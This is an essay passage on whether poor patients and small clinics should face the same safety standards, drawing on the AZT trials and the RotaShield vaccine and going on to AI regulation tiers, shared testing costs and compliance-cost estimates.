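Doctors and ethicists were arguing about double standards long before clinics used AI. In 1994, a trial in the United States and France found that the drug zidovudine, or AZT, reduced the share of babies who caught HIV from their mothers from 25.5% to 8.3%, according to *A time for new north–south relationships in global health*. Women took it five times a day from as early as the 14th week of pregnancy and received it through a drip during labour, and their babies took it for six weeks. This treatment became standard care in the United States that year. Most of the 500,000 or so babies who caught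 HIV from their mothers each year were born in developing countries, where the treatment was too expensive and complicated for most health systems.

Researchers then tried shorter, cheaper courses in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean, and many of the trials gave some of the women a placebo. The advocacy group Public Citizen wrote to the US health secretary that nine US-funded trials would lead to the deaths of as many as 1,002 newborns. In *The Ethics of Clinical Research in Third World Countries*, an editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Angell (1997) compared the trials to the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Placebos are normally acceptable only if doctors are unsure whether a treatment works, and critics thought the 1994 trial had removed that doubt.

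Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who then led the US National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), replied in *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries* (1997). They argued that nobody had proved the long course effective in poorer countries, which could not afford it anyway, and that a placebo group would give a definite answer for the setting where the trial took place. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Tuskegee Redux?*, defenders also said that placebos gave faster answers and that African and Asian review boards had approved the trials.

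Defenders also argued that a fairer-looking trial, comparing the short course with the long one, might have led researchers to reject the short course as worse, even if it was much better than the nothing that most women were getting. *It is not just about “the trial* describes this reasoning.

The results from Bangkok partly support this. CDC's *Administration of Zidovudine During Late Pregnancy and Delivery* describes a trial of 397 women, half of whom took zidovudine from the 36th week until delivery. HIV passed to 17 babies (9.2%) in the treated group and 35 (18.6%) in the placebo group. The short course halved the risk and cost $50, while the long course had cut the risk by two-thirds and cost $800. The final analysis, *Short-Course Zidovudine for Perinatal HIV-1 Transmission in Bangkok, Thailand* (1999), reported rates of 9.4% and 18.9%.

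The placebo group also prevented a misleading comparison with older records. At the same hospitals a few years earlier, 24.2% of untreated women had passed on the virus, a higher rate than in the placebo group. If the researchers had compared the new course only with those records, a useless drug could have seemed to prevent nearly a quarter of infections. After the Bangkok result, CDC stopped enrolling women in the placebo group of a similar trial in Côte d'Ivoire and offered everyone the short course.

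The critics' strongest point is still the 35 infected babies in the placebo group. If the long course had worked as well in Bangkok as in the 1994 trial, about 12 of them would have caught HIV. Public Citizen's *New England Journal of Medicine Study Proves Mother-Infant HIV Prevention Trials* (2000) cites a later Thai study that gave zidovudine to every woman. That study is good evidence that researchers could compare courses without a placebo, but not that they could have learned as quickly whether a short course was better than no treatment.

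The Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of research ethics, does not settle the matter either. It generally requires researchers to test new treatments against the "best proven intervention", but *Setting a Minimum Standard of Care in Clinical Trials* notes that this could mean the best in the world or the best available locally. *Racist exploitation or exploitation of racism?* objects that the argument about methods ignored the more basic problem that people could not afford an existing treatment.

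Giving the long course to the 199 women in the placebo group would have cost about $160,000, which the sponsors of an international trial could presumably have paid. Giving it to all the estimated 20,000 women with HIV who gave birth in Thailand each year would have cost $16 million a year, against $1 million for the short course. Cost is therefore a much stronger reason to adopt the short course as national policy than to leave the trial's own participants untreated. Pierik (2015) observes that a trial can save lives and exploit people at the same time.

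### The vaccine that the United States withdrew

RotaShield was the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. The FDA approved it in August 1998, and it prevented about 80% of severe illness. By July 1999, doctors had reported 15 cases of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. The maker withdrew the vaccine that October, when confirmed cases had reached 101. These figures come from *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*, which reports no deaths from the vaccine.

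Estimates put the risk at about one extra case of intussusception per 10,000 vaccinated children. *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* calls the rotavirus vaccine's withdrawal prudent for the United States, where the virus killed only 20 to 60 children a year. Worldwide, however, it killed 352,000 to 592,000 people a year, mostly in low-income countries. Intussusception is also more dangerous in poorer countries, where up to 25% of cases are fatal, according to *Acute intestinal intussusception among children under five years of age*.

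The table gives a rough comparison based on about 4 million births a year in the United States and 130 million worldwide, the low estimate of world deaths, and the assumption that the vaccine would have worked half as well outside the United States.

| Per 100,000 vaccinated infants | United States | World average |
|---|---|---|
| Rotavirus deaths without the vaccine | 0.5 to 1.5 | 270 |
| Deaths the vaccine would prevent | 0.4 to 1.2 | 108 |
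| Extra cases of intussusception | 10 | 10 |
| Deaths from those cases | Few or none | Up to 2.5 |

On these figures, the vaccine would have prevented at least 40 deaths worldwide for each one it caused, and the ratio would be higher in the poorest countries. In the United States, it would have prevented one death for every 8 to 25 bowel obstructions it caused, though it would also have prevented some hospital stays.

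No poor country had refused RotaShield based on its own calculation. The vaccine was on sale only in the United States, and the end of the US recommendation led to its withdrawal worldwide, according to *A benefit–risk analysis of rotavirus vaccination, France, 2015*. *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* estimates that failing to test and deploy it further over the following decade may have led to millions of deaths. Under the table's assumptions, vaccinating every infant in the world would have saved about 140,000 lives a year, or 1.4 million in a decade. Saving millions would have required near-universal vaccination straight away, and either better protection than the table assumes or more rotavirus deaths than the low estimate.

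Defenders of a single standard can reply that the risk in poor countries was unknown. *Current and new rotavirus vaccines* warns that safety results from richer countries may not apply to poorer ones, and no country outside the United States had used RotaShield routinely. They can also point to the next vaccines, RotaTeq and Rotarix, which each went through trials of more than 60,000 infants before approval. *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination*, a model of 135 low- and middle-income countries, estimated one extra case of intussusception per 46,000 fully vaccinated children. It also estimated that the vaccines would prevent about 74,000 deaths and cause 201, a ratio of 369 to 1.

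The newer vaccines were clearly better, but that does not justify leaving children with no vaccine in the meantime. Companies could have developed them while RotaShield was in use. Uncertainty about its risk in poor countries was a good reason to run a large safety trial there, and the death toll made that trial urgent. Even if the risk of intussusception had been ten times higher, the table's figures would still favour the vaccine.

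### One threshold or one way of weighing

A single standard could mean a single threshold, such as a ban on any vaccine that causes intussusception in more than one child in 20,000. RotaShield would fail that test everywhere. It could also mean a single way of weighing risk against benefit, in which every life counts the same and regulators compare a product with what people would otherwise have. RotaShield would then be a doubtful choice in the United States but an easy one where rotavirus killed many children. The short course of zidovudine would be a poor choice for a woman who could get the long one.

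The weighing approach seems fairer to poor people in the vaccine case. The threshold would protect them from a small risk but leave them exposed to a far larger one, simply because rich countries no longer faced it.

It is hard to decide what people would have without an unvetted tool. In the invented example of the poor clinics, there are 30 injuries per 10,000 people with no tool and 10 with a vetted one. Suppose there would be 25 with an unvetted tool. A regulator who compares it with nothing would approve it and prevent 5 injuries per 10,000 people, but paying for the vetted tool would prevent 20. For a nurse with no budget, the unvetted tool is better than nothing. But a government that could fund the vetted tool has a third choice, and it can use "better than nothing" as an excuse for not paying.

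A regulator also needs good evidence to weigh a tool's benefits against its harms. Rotavirus killed so many people that even rough figures gave a clear answer. A poor clinic considering an AI tool seldom knows how many patients it harms now, let alone how many the tool would harm. Providers could then claim that almost any product is better than nothing, and nobody at the clinic could prove them wrong. A threshold, such as a minimum sensitivity in a properly run study, is cruder but much easier to check.

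The Bangkok trial suggests a way to combine the two. Its organisers tested a cheaper, less effective treatment with the kind of randomised trial that a rich country would expect for an expensive one. For AI, this would mean demanding equally good evidence about every tool but basing the pass mark on the alternatives that people could realistically get. Poor clinics could then use a simpler tool without having to guess whether it works. But somebody would still have to pay for the evidence, as government agencies did in Bangkok, and a lower pass mark does not make a study much cheaper.

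## The case for lighter duties or shared costs

A regulator can make tested tools cheaper for poor clinics through tiering or cost sharing. Tiering sets lighter requirements for some organisations or uses, while cost sharing keeps the evidence requirements the same and splits the cost. Supporters of either approach accept that a large fixed cost can push small buyers towards unvetted tools, and that patients at poor clinics need a sound product as much as anyone else does.

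### What lawmakers use to draw the line

Tiered laws set duties based on how a system is used, how large the company is, how much it earns or spends, or how much computation went into training the model. If regulators know how a system is used, they can judge how badly a mistake could hurt someone, and training compute gives a rough idea of how capable a model is. Headcount and revenue mostly indicate whether a company can afford to comply. Size alone is a poor guide to danger, because five people can build a dangerous tool.

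| Law | What decides the duties | Who gets lighter duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as amended | The use | Lower-risk uses, with simpler paperwork for smaller providers | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute, then revenue | Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less | In force since January 2026 |
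| New York's RAISE Act | Training compute, then revenue | Much the same group as in California | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | The decision that the tool influences | No group by size, but most health care providers are largely exempt | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

### Europe simplifies the paperwork

The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk. The law bans companies of any size from nine practices, including social scoring. High-risk uses include software that scores exams, sorts job applicants or decides who gets a loan, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery. Most AI systems fall below that level.

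Providers of high-risk systems have to use suitable training and test data, document how the system meets the rules, and run a quality management system. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring and lending, and a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. In June, Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, for an amendment that postponed them, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline, and moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. A retina reader would probably have the later date. Lawmakers said the main reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance more expensive than expected.

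The amendment also helps smaller companies. Small and medium-sized providers can put their technical documentation on a simplified official form, which outside assessors must accept. So can "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the medium-sized category. A simplified quality system, which the original law offered only to the smallest firms, is now open to any small or medium-sized provider without partner or linked companies. For small mid-caps, the maximum fine is now the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover. The tool must still meet the same requirements, and providers of any size must respect "the degree of rigour and the level of protection" that the law requires. In *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026), the trade association ACT welcomes several of the changes. It had lobbied against the high-risk duties as disproportionate for small companies.

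Nearly all of these concessions go to companies that build AI, so they help a rural clinic only if they make its tools cheaper. As a deployer, the clinic gets official guidance and a softer duty to support staff training. If it has to assess a tool's effect on people's rights, it also gets a template questionnaire. Small deployers must still meet the other duties that apply to them.

Another change could matter more to poor buyers. If a system is on the market before the new dates, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. One early sale exempts every later copy of the same model. If a provider first sells a retina reader in 2027 and doesn't change the design, a private clinic that buys it in 2029 gets a tool that never had to meet the high-risk rules, although medical device law still applies. The old design may well be cheaper than a new one, so the clinics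 with the least money have the most reason to choose it. Tools meant for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030, and heavily updated software will lose it sooner.

### California and New York count computation and revenue

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It covers frontier developers, companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,000 years to do that. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the main duties, including transparency reports, critical safety incident reports and whistleblower protections. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage their models' risks.

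New York has moved towards the same design. Its RAISE Act originally covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Lawmakers then adopted California's revenue test for the heavier duties. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

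One weakness of the revenue test is that it can impose different duties on companies whose models could do the same damage. If two companies train equally capable models, and one earned $600 million last year while the other earned $400 million, only the first has to publish a framework. The second still has to produce a transparency report, so the public loses only part of the protection.

Neither law does much for patients at the rural clinic. Training a retina reader takes a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations, as does training many of the general models that staff can download. Companies that only use other people's models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers under New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That exclusion makes sense in a law about the most powerful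 models, whose dangers do not depend on any one clinic. But a company's exemption from these laws does not show that its product is safe for patients.

### Colorado drops its exemption and most of the duties

The 2024 Colorado AI Act came closest to the exemption small deployers want. It would have required organisations that use high-risk AI to run a risk-management programme and carry out impact assessments. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could have skipped both if they used the system as its developer intended, did not train it on their own data, and passed on any impact assessment the developer had given them.

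The act never took effect. Critics complained that it was too broad and would burden Colorado businesses that adopt AI, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). On 14 May 2026, less than two months before the act was due to start, the governor signed a replacement. The new law is due to apply from January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

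The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers tools that influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans, schooling, insurance, health care or public services. It does not exempt small organisations, so a small lender has to tell applicants that it uses such a tool, which it can do with a prominent notice. If the decision goes against someone, the lender has 30 days to explain the tool's role. The applicant can then correct wrong data and ask for a person to review the decision, as far as that is "commercially reasonable". The lender must also keep records for three years.

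A small lender could probably manage all of that. But according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), Colorado has dropped the impact assessments for everyone, including banks that could easily afford them. The state now treats large and small deployers alike by requiring much less of the large ones.

Under the new law, most health care providers only have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, though they have extra duties for decisions about jobs and financial assistance. Medical devices under FDA oversight are exempt from the main duties. The rural clinic's obligations would therefore come mostly from federal rules and its accreditor.

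In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override all three states, give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models.

### The danger does not shrink with the clinic

The main objection to setting duties by an organisation's size is that harm depends on what a tool is used for and whom it affects. A false all-clear is as dangerous for a diabetic patient at a clinic with 49 employees as at one with 51. A law that exempts small deployers from testing puts the risk where people are least likely to notice a mistake. Regulators would have little reason to look for untested tools at an exempt clinic, and could not order it to stop using one they found.

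Supporters of size tiers can reply that a check does less good at a small site for the same money. Suppose a local check costs €10,000 and prevents one injury per 1,000 patients. At a hospital group with 20,000 patients, it prevents 20 injuries at €500 each. At a clinic with 400 patients, each injury prevented costs €25,000. A government with a limited budget should start with the hospital group. But 50 such clinics also have 20,000 patients in total, so exempting them all would leave as many people exposed as exempting the group. The high cost per injury prevented is a better reason to find a cheaper way to check small clinics than to stop checking them.

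How much safety a lighter tier can give up depends on how many more clinics comply as a result. In the invented example, patients of poor clinics suffered 28 injuries per 10,000 people under the strict rule, against 20 under the old rule, because only 30% of clinics complied. Suppose a lighter tier raises compliance to 70%, and the remaining clinics still split between unvetted tools and no tool in the same proportions.

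| Injuries per 10,000 with a lightly vetted tool | Average for all patients of poor clinics | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10, as safe as full vetting | 17.7 | Better than both the old rule and the strict rule |
| 13.3 | 20 | Equal to the old rule |
| 20 | 24.7 | Worse than the old rule, better than the strict rule |
| 24.7 | 28 | Equal to the strict rule |

The lighter tier is better overall than the strict rule even if it makes vetted tools twice as dangerous, but it is better than the old rule only if it makes them less than a third more dangerous. Patients of the 30% of clinics that would have complied anyway are worse off if the lighter tier allows any extra harm.

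### Keeping the duty with the provider

Lawmakers could meet the objection by exempting the clinic but not the company that sells it the tool, so that only the local check is lost. This would also avoid the problem that Laufer and colleagues found with weak rules on downstream companies. Colorado's abandoned exemption partly worked this way, because a small deployer had to pass on any assessment the developer had supplied.

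Current laws put some of this into practice. If someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one in the EU, the original provider has to hand over technical documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing. Colorado's new law requires developers to tell each deployer what the tool is for, where it should not be used and how to monitor it, and to announce important updates. If a court finds unlawful discrimination, it divides liability between developer and deployer according to fault. Neither can use a contract to shift its share onto the other, so a small lender need not accept all the risk to buy a tool.

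Provider duties protect people least when staff turn to a general chatbot, because the EU and Colorado both make exceptions for uses the provider has ruled out. In the EU, a provider has no duty to help if it has clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. In Colorado, a chatbot that answers consumers' questions can fall outside the law if nobody markets or intends it for decisions about people's lives and its terms of use forbid that use. A landlord who asks such a chatbot to rank tenants probably still has a deployer's duties, but the chatbot's maker owes the landlord no documentation and is not liable under that law for a use it did not intend. These exceptions are fair to providers, who cannot test for every misuse.

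Somebody also has to enforce the duties. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new disclosure rules. The state gave its law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

Even a well-tested product may work badly with a particular clinic's camera or patients. The provider could itself check for this at the clinic as part of the sale, but it would then avoid small customers or charge a higher price, which the clinic may be unable to pay.

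### A test that 50 clinics can use

Test results are expensive to produce, but sharing them costs almost nothing. If one clinic sends another a study of an AI tool that reads retinal images, both can use it. Economists call such goods non-rival, unlike a camera, which two clinics cannot use at the same time.

Suppose a thorough independent test costs €300,000, close to the figures Cohen heard from large hospital systems, and each clinic also needs a €10,000 local check. A clinic that does everything alone pays €310,000. If 50 clinics share the test, each pays €6,000 towards it and €10,000 for its own check, or €16,000 in total.

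| Clinics that share the test | Each clinic's share | Local check | Total for each clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €300,000 | €10,000 | €310,000 |
| 10 | €30,000 | €10,000 | €40,000 |
| 50 | €6,000 | €10,000 | €16,000 |
| 150 | €2,000 | €10,000 | €12,000 |
| 500 | €600 | €10,000 | €10,600 |

Together, the 50 clinics spend €800,000 instead of €15.5 million. Each clinic gets most of its saving while the pool is still small. Once more than 30 clinics have joined, each pays more for its local check than for its share of the test, and new members lower its costs only slightly. A clinic that can spare only €8,000 cannot take part however large the pool grows, unless someone pays for its local check or finds a cheaper way to do it.

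Sharing costs also leaves small clinics at some disadvantage. A clinic with 400 patients and a €16,000 bill pays €40 per patient, while a hospital group with 20,000 patients that does everything alone, with one local check, pays €15.50 per patient.

Clinics can reuse a test result only while the tool, its purpose and the patients stay similar. If the provider changes the model substantially every year and the pool repeats the whole test, each of the 50 clinics pays €6,000 a year on top of its local checks. A test done with expensive cameras on city patients may be of little use to any of the clinics.

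Relying on one test also means that a mistake in it affects every clinic. If the test has an 80% chance of catching a serious flaw, then one time in five it will miss the flaw and all 50 clinics will start using a faulty tool. A second, independent test of the same quality would cut the chance of missing the flaw to one in 25. It would raise each clinic's bill to €22,000, still far below €310,000.

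### Why clinics may fail to share

Sharing can fail even when it would benefit everyone, because clinics can afford different amounts. Suppose 20 of the 50 clinics can spare €15,000, another 15 can spare €18,000, and the last 15 can spare €25,000. Together they have €945,000, more than enough for the €800,000 bill. But if everyone pays the same €16,000, the poorest 20 leave. The remaining 30 must then pay €20,000 each, so the middle 15 leave. That raises the price to €30,000, and the last 15 leave too.

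The pool remains viable if each clinic pays according to its means. Fees of €14,000, €16,000 and €19,000 would raise €805,000, and every clinic could afford its fee. This is also a form of tiering, but the clinics pay different prices for the same evidence.

Clinics also have a reason to wait. If the pool publishes its result, a clinic that paid nothing can read it as easily as one that paid €6,000. Each clinic would like the others to pay first, so the test may never happen. The pool could keep the result for members only, but then some outsiders would use the tool without knowing the result, even though sending them the report would cost nothing. This is why many people want someone other than the clinics to pay.

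### Who would pay

If the state paid for testing, it could publish every result, and no clinic would gain by waiting. But it would be hard to decide which tools to test. A provider that gets a free €300,000 test has little reason to hold back a weak product, so 30 providers could cost taxpayers €9 million. A deposit refunded only if the tool passes would discourage providers with the weakest products, although it would be harder on small providers. Officials who have promoted a tool may also be slow to publish a bad result about it.

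Providers can recover the cost of testing from sales, and they know their products best. But a tester who depends on providers for work has a reason to be lenient, particularly if an unhappy provider can switch to another tester. The EU amendment partly addresses this for some systems, such as certain biometric tools that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission assigns the assessment to an approved outside body and can withdraw the work if the body does it badly. The provider pays that body directly but does not choose it. The arrangement does not cover medical devices, and it would not stop a provider from testing its tool mainly on the patients of profitable customers and leaving out those of poor clinics.

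Health insurers save money when early treatment prevents blindness. But an insurer that covers a fifth of a clinic's patients would get only about a fifth of the savings if it paid for the whole test. Its rivals would benefit for free, and it would lose the savings from patients who later changed insurer. An insurer might also prefer a tool that sends fewer people to specialists, because that cuts this year's costs even if the tool misses disease. Companies that insure clinics against lawsuits save money when claims fall, so they have less reason to prevent harm to poor patients, who may never make a claim.

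Large deployers already test tools, so sharing the results would cost them little. They could also save money by joining a pool. If the hospital group and the 50 clinics split the €300,000 by number of patients, the group would pay €150,000, half of what it would pay alone. Each clinic would pay €3,000 plus its local check. But a group that pays half the bill will probably choose which tool to test, and it will want the test to use its own cameras and patients. It may also worry that a clinic will sue if the result is wrong. A law could force large hospitals to publish whatever they find, but each would then have a reason to let another hospital test the tool first.

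## What compliance costs large and small organisations

A small organisation gains from sharing a test only if the test is expensive and costs about the same whoever buys it. The most quoted figures for AI compliance costs concern the European Union. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a pro-industry think tank, warned in a 2021 press release that the proposed AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and a typical smaller company up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) still cites the €400,000 figure, alongside an estimate that compliance could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system.

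All of these figures go back to one report, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which Renda, Arroyo and colleagues finished for the European Commission in April 2021, years before the law's text was final.

### What the Commission's study counted

The 17% covers five duties for one high-risk system: suitable training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. It is an upper limit because it assumes the company was doing none of this already. An outside check of the system would cost another €23,000, or 13.5% of the investment. The system would therefore have cost about €170,000 to build, and 17% of that is about €29,000.

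The much larger figures are for the quality management system that the Act also requires, meaning the procedures and staff a company uses to control how it designs and makes its products. For these figures, Renda and colleagues relied on Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, who worked through the case of a company with 100 staff launching one medical device.

| Cost for a company of 100 people | No quality system yet | Already has one |
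|---|---|---|
| Set up or upgrade the system, train staff | €81,700 to €161,700 | €6,450 |
| Outside audit of the system | €32,550 to €65,100 | €32,550 to €65,100 |
| Set up and audit information security | €62,550 | €62,550 |
| Write the documents | €13,200 to €33,200 | €13,200 to €33,200 |
| Outside review of the product's documents | €3,000 to €7,500 | €3,000 to €7,500 |
| **One-off total** | **€193,000 to €330,050** | **€117,750 to €174,800** |
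| Each year afterwards | €71,400 | €71,400 |

An audit costs €9,000 a year, and one full-time employee to look after the system costs €62,400 a year. Renda and colleagues describe that employee as an ordinary business cost for a company that already has a quality system, but still count the salary in the total.

People have quoted these figures for five years, but the evidence for them is thin. They come from one expert's experience with medical devices, which the team then showed to a workshop. Of the 11 participants who answered, six thought his figures the most realistic. Some of the team's choices suggest the real cost is higher. It priced staff time at €32 an hour, which most of the workshop's experts thought too low for AI specialists. It also left out lawyers, who charged between €250 and €1,600 an hour, and the sales a company loses while it waits for a certificate.

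### The argument over €31 billion and €400,000

CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller seemed to have applied the 17% to all spending on AI in Europe. The main duties cover only high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total, and most companies already do part of the required work.

CEPS was right about the total. The study's own projections for 2021 to 2025, including outside checks, add up to about €4.4 billion for Europe, a seventh of Mueller's figure. Mueller told Tech Monitor that the 10% was arbitrary and that up to 35% of the economy was exposed. CEPS and the Commission answered that the law covers particular uses, such as grading students, not whole sectors. Even with 35% in place of 10%, the total would only reach about €15 billion.

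The €400,000 figure is better supported. CEPS complained that its numbers were "actually different" and guessed that Mueller had added the €330,000 for setting up to the €71,400 for a year's upkeep. But Renda and colleagues had done that addition themselves and published a first-year cost of €264,400 to €401,450. The figure is therefore about the top of the study's range for a company of 100 people that starts from nothing. Mueller's mistake was to apply it to a small business, which Tech Monitor describes as one with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover.

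The Commission's other defence was that almost no company would have to build a quality system from scratch. An official called this a "truly exceptional case", since most of these companies already have such a system under product safety law. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff left the cost out of their impact assessment because they thought including it would be misleading. Mueller replied that, if so, the rules would favour established companies over new ones, and that the Commission could safely offer to refund any company that had to pay.

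On who gets priced out, I find Mueller's reply stronger than the defence. The Commission may well have been right about most companies, but the exceptions are likely to be young and small, and the displacement argument is about those companies.

### Ten people and a thousand people

Renda and colleagues also estimated how the bill changes with size. They assumed that half of most set-up and audit costs are fixed and that the other half grows with the number of staff, which they used as a rough measure of how complex the AI system is. The yearly costs are entirely fixed. For a company with no quality system, the first-year cost is then

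low estimate: €167,100 + €97,300 × (staff ÷ 100)

high estimate: €235,625 + €165,825 × (staff ÷ 100)

The formula stops at 100 staff, and the study has no figure for a company of 1,000, so the table gives that company two rows. In one, it pays what a company of 100 would pay for the same product. In the other, its costs keep rising with staff. I assume revenue of €200,000 per employee, the ratio for a company with 50 staff and a turnover of €10 million.

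| Staff | Revenue | First-year cost | Share of revenue | Later years, share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | €2 million | €177,000 to €252,000 | 8.8% to 12.6% | 3.6% |
| 50 | €10 million | €216,000 to €319,000 | 2.2% to 3.2% | 0.7% |
| 100 | €20 million | €264,000 to €401,000 | 1.3% to 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 1,000, cost stops rising at 100 staff | €200 million | €264,000 to €401,000 | 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.04% |
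| 1,000, cost keeps rising | €200 million | €1.1 million to €1.9 million | 0.6% to 0.9% | 0.04% |

Meeting the five duties could add up to €29,000 for each system, or about 1.5% of the ten-person company's revenue. The burden on that company is at least 13 times as heavy as on the 1,000-person company.

Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, calculated that compliance would take 40% of the profit of an average smaller European company with a turnover of €10 million and a 10% margin. That calculation combines the cost for a company of 100 people with the revenue of a company of about 50. Using the study's figure for 50 people, the cost is 22% to 32% of profit. For the company of ten, though, a 10% margin is €200,000, so the first year's costs would take roughly all of it.

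This estimate assumes that half of the set-up cost is fixed, which nobody measured. If every set-up cost instead shrank in proportion to staff, the company of ten would still pay €91,000 to €104,000 in the first year, or about 5% of its revenue, because the estimate still includes a full-time compliance employee. A company of ten would surely try to make that a part-time job.

The other big unknown is whether the company already has a quality system. If it does, and the compliance officer counts as an ordinary cost, the company of ten pays €73,000 to €105,000 in the first year and about €9,000 a year after that. The simplified quality system that the 2026 amendment offers smaller providers should also reduce the cost.

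These are the provider's costs, and each customer's share depends on how many customers the provider has. A first-year cost of €252,000 is about €500 for each of 500 clinics, but €12,600 for each of 20. The averages therefore greatly understate the burden on a small provider that serves a small market, such as a tool for a minority language or a rare disease, and on its customers.

Small companies can also decide not to build regulated AI, and some told Renda and colleagues that they might. In the study, this lowers the total cost of compliance, which is correct as accounting because a tool that nobody builds costs nothing to certify. But the people who would have used it either go without or find something else. According to the UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, totals of this kind also leave out costs passed on to consumers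 and any uneven effect on smaller companies.

### What data protection rules cost

What companies have actually spent on compliance is better evidence than forecasts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to organisations of nearly every size, including clinics and schools. It puts duties directly on the organisations that use personal data, so in that respect it is closer to a duty on AI deployers than the AI Act's duties on providers are.

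Renda and colleagues collected several estimates of what smaller organisations spent on it:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Christensen and colleagues, a 2013 forecast | €3,000 to €7,200 a year for an average smaller company |
| SIA Partners, 2017 | €330 to €495 per employee |
| A small software company, 2018 | $21,700, with strict privacy practices already in place |
| Survey of Dublin companies, 2018 | About €5,000 for nine in ten smaller companies, and more than €20,000 for over four in ten larger ones |
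| Survey of small businesses, 2019 | €1,000 to €50,000 for 51%, and more than that for 18% |
| DataGrail, 2020 | More than $100,000 for 74% of smaller companies, and more than €1 million for 34% of large ones |

The estimates vary widely, partly because they count different things. DataGrail sells privacy software, so it has an interest in a high estimate. Most of the other estimates put the cost for a smaller company between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of euros. For a company with €2 million in revenue, spending €5,000 would take 0.25% of revenue.

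The yearly cost of compliance is modest in absolute terms, but Christensen and colleagues expected it to take 16% to 40% of a smaller company's IT budget, which implies a budget of only about €18,000.

The two surveys that separate small organisations from large ones suggest that the small ones paid more per employee. The SIA Partners figure can't be used to test this, because it is a flat rate per employee and so assumes that they did not. If DataGrail's smaller company had 100 staff and spent $100,000, it paid about $1,000 a head. If its large company had 5,000 staff and spent €1 million, it paid about €200 a head. In the Dublin survey, a company of ten that spent €5,000 paid €500 a head, and a company of 1,000 would have had to spend €500,000 to match it. Some companies of that size may have spent that much, since the survey's top answer, "upwards of" €20,000, had no upper limit.

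All of these figures describe organisations that stayed in the market and paid to comply, so they leave out any that closed a service or ignored the law. Renda and colleagues mention that the GDPR deterred some smaller foreign companies from entering the EU market, but they caution against overstating the effect. Voss complained that the Commission's impact assessment for the GDPR had counted the savings from having one law across Europe but left out companies' compliance costs.

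The comparison with the AI Act is also rough, because the GDPR imposed a small cost on a very large number of organisations, while the Act imposes a large cost on few. At SIA Partners' rate, a company of ten people would pay €3,300 to €4,950 to comply with the GDPR, about a fiftieth of what the Act could cost the same company as a new provider of high-risk AI. Most small deployers will never pay that larger cost directly.

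### How many American hospitals test their AI

Researchers ask US hospitals every year whether they use AI and whether they check it. Paige Nong and colleagues published an analysis of the 2023 survey in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. It covered 2,425 hospitals, of which 65% used predictive models, for example to flag patients who might soon get worse, according to the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*. Of the hospitals using models, 61% tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias, as mentioned earlier. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to have models and to test them.

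The federal figures for the following year are much higher. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI tested it for accuracy and 74% for bias. The gap between these figures and Nong's reflects a difference in counting, not a transformation in hospitals' habits within a year. Hospitals could answer that they had tested all, most, some, few or none of their models. Nong's figures count only "all" or "most", while the later ones also count "some" and "few".

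| Share of hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least a few for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested at least a few for bias | 73% | 74% |

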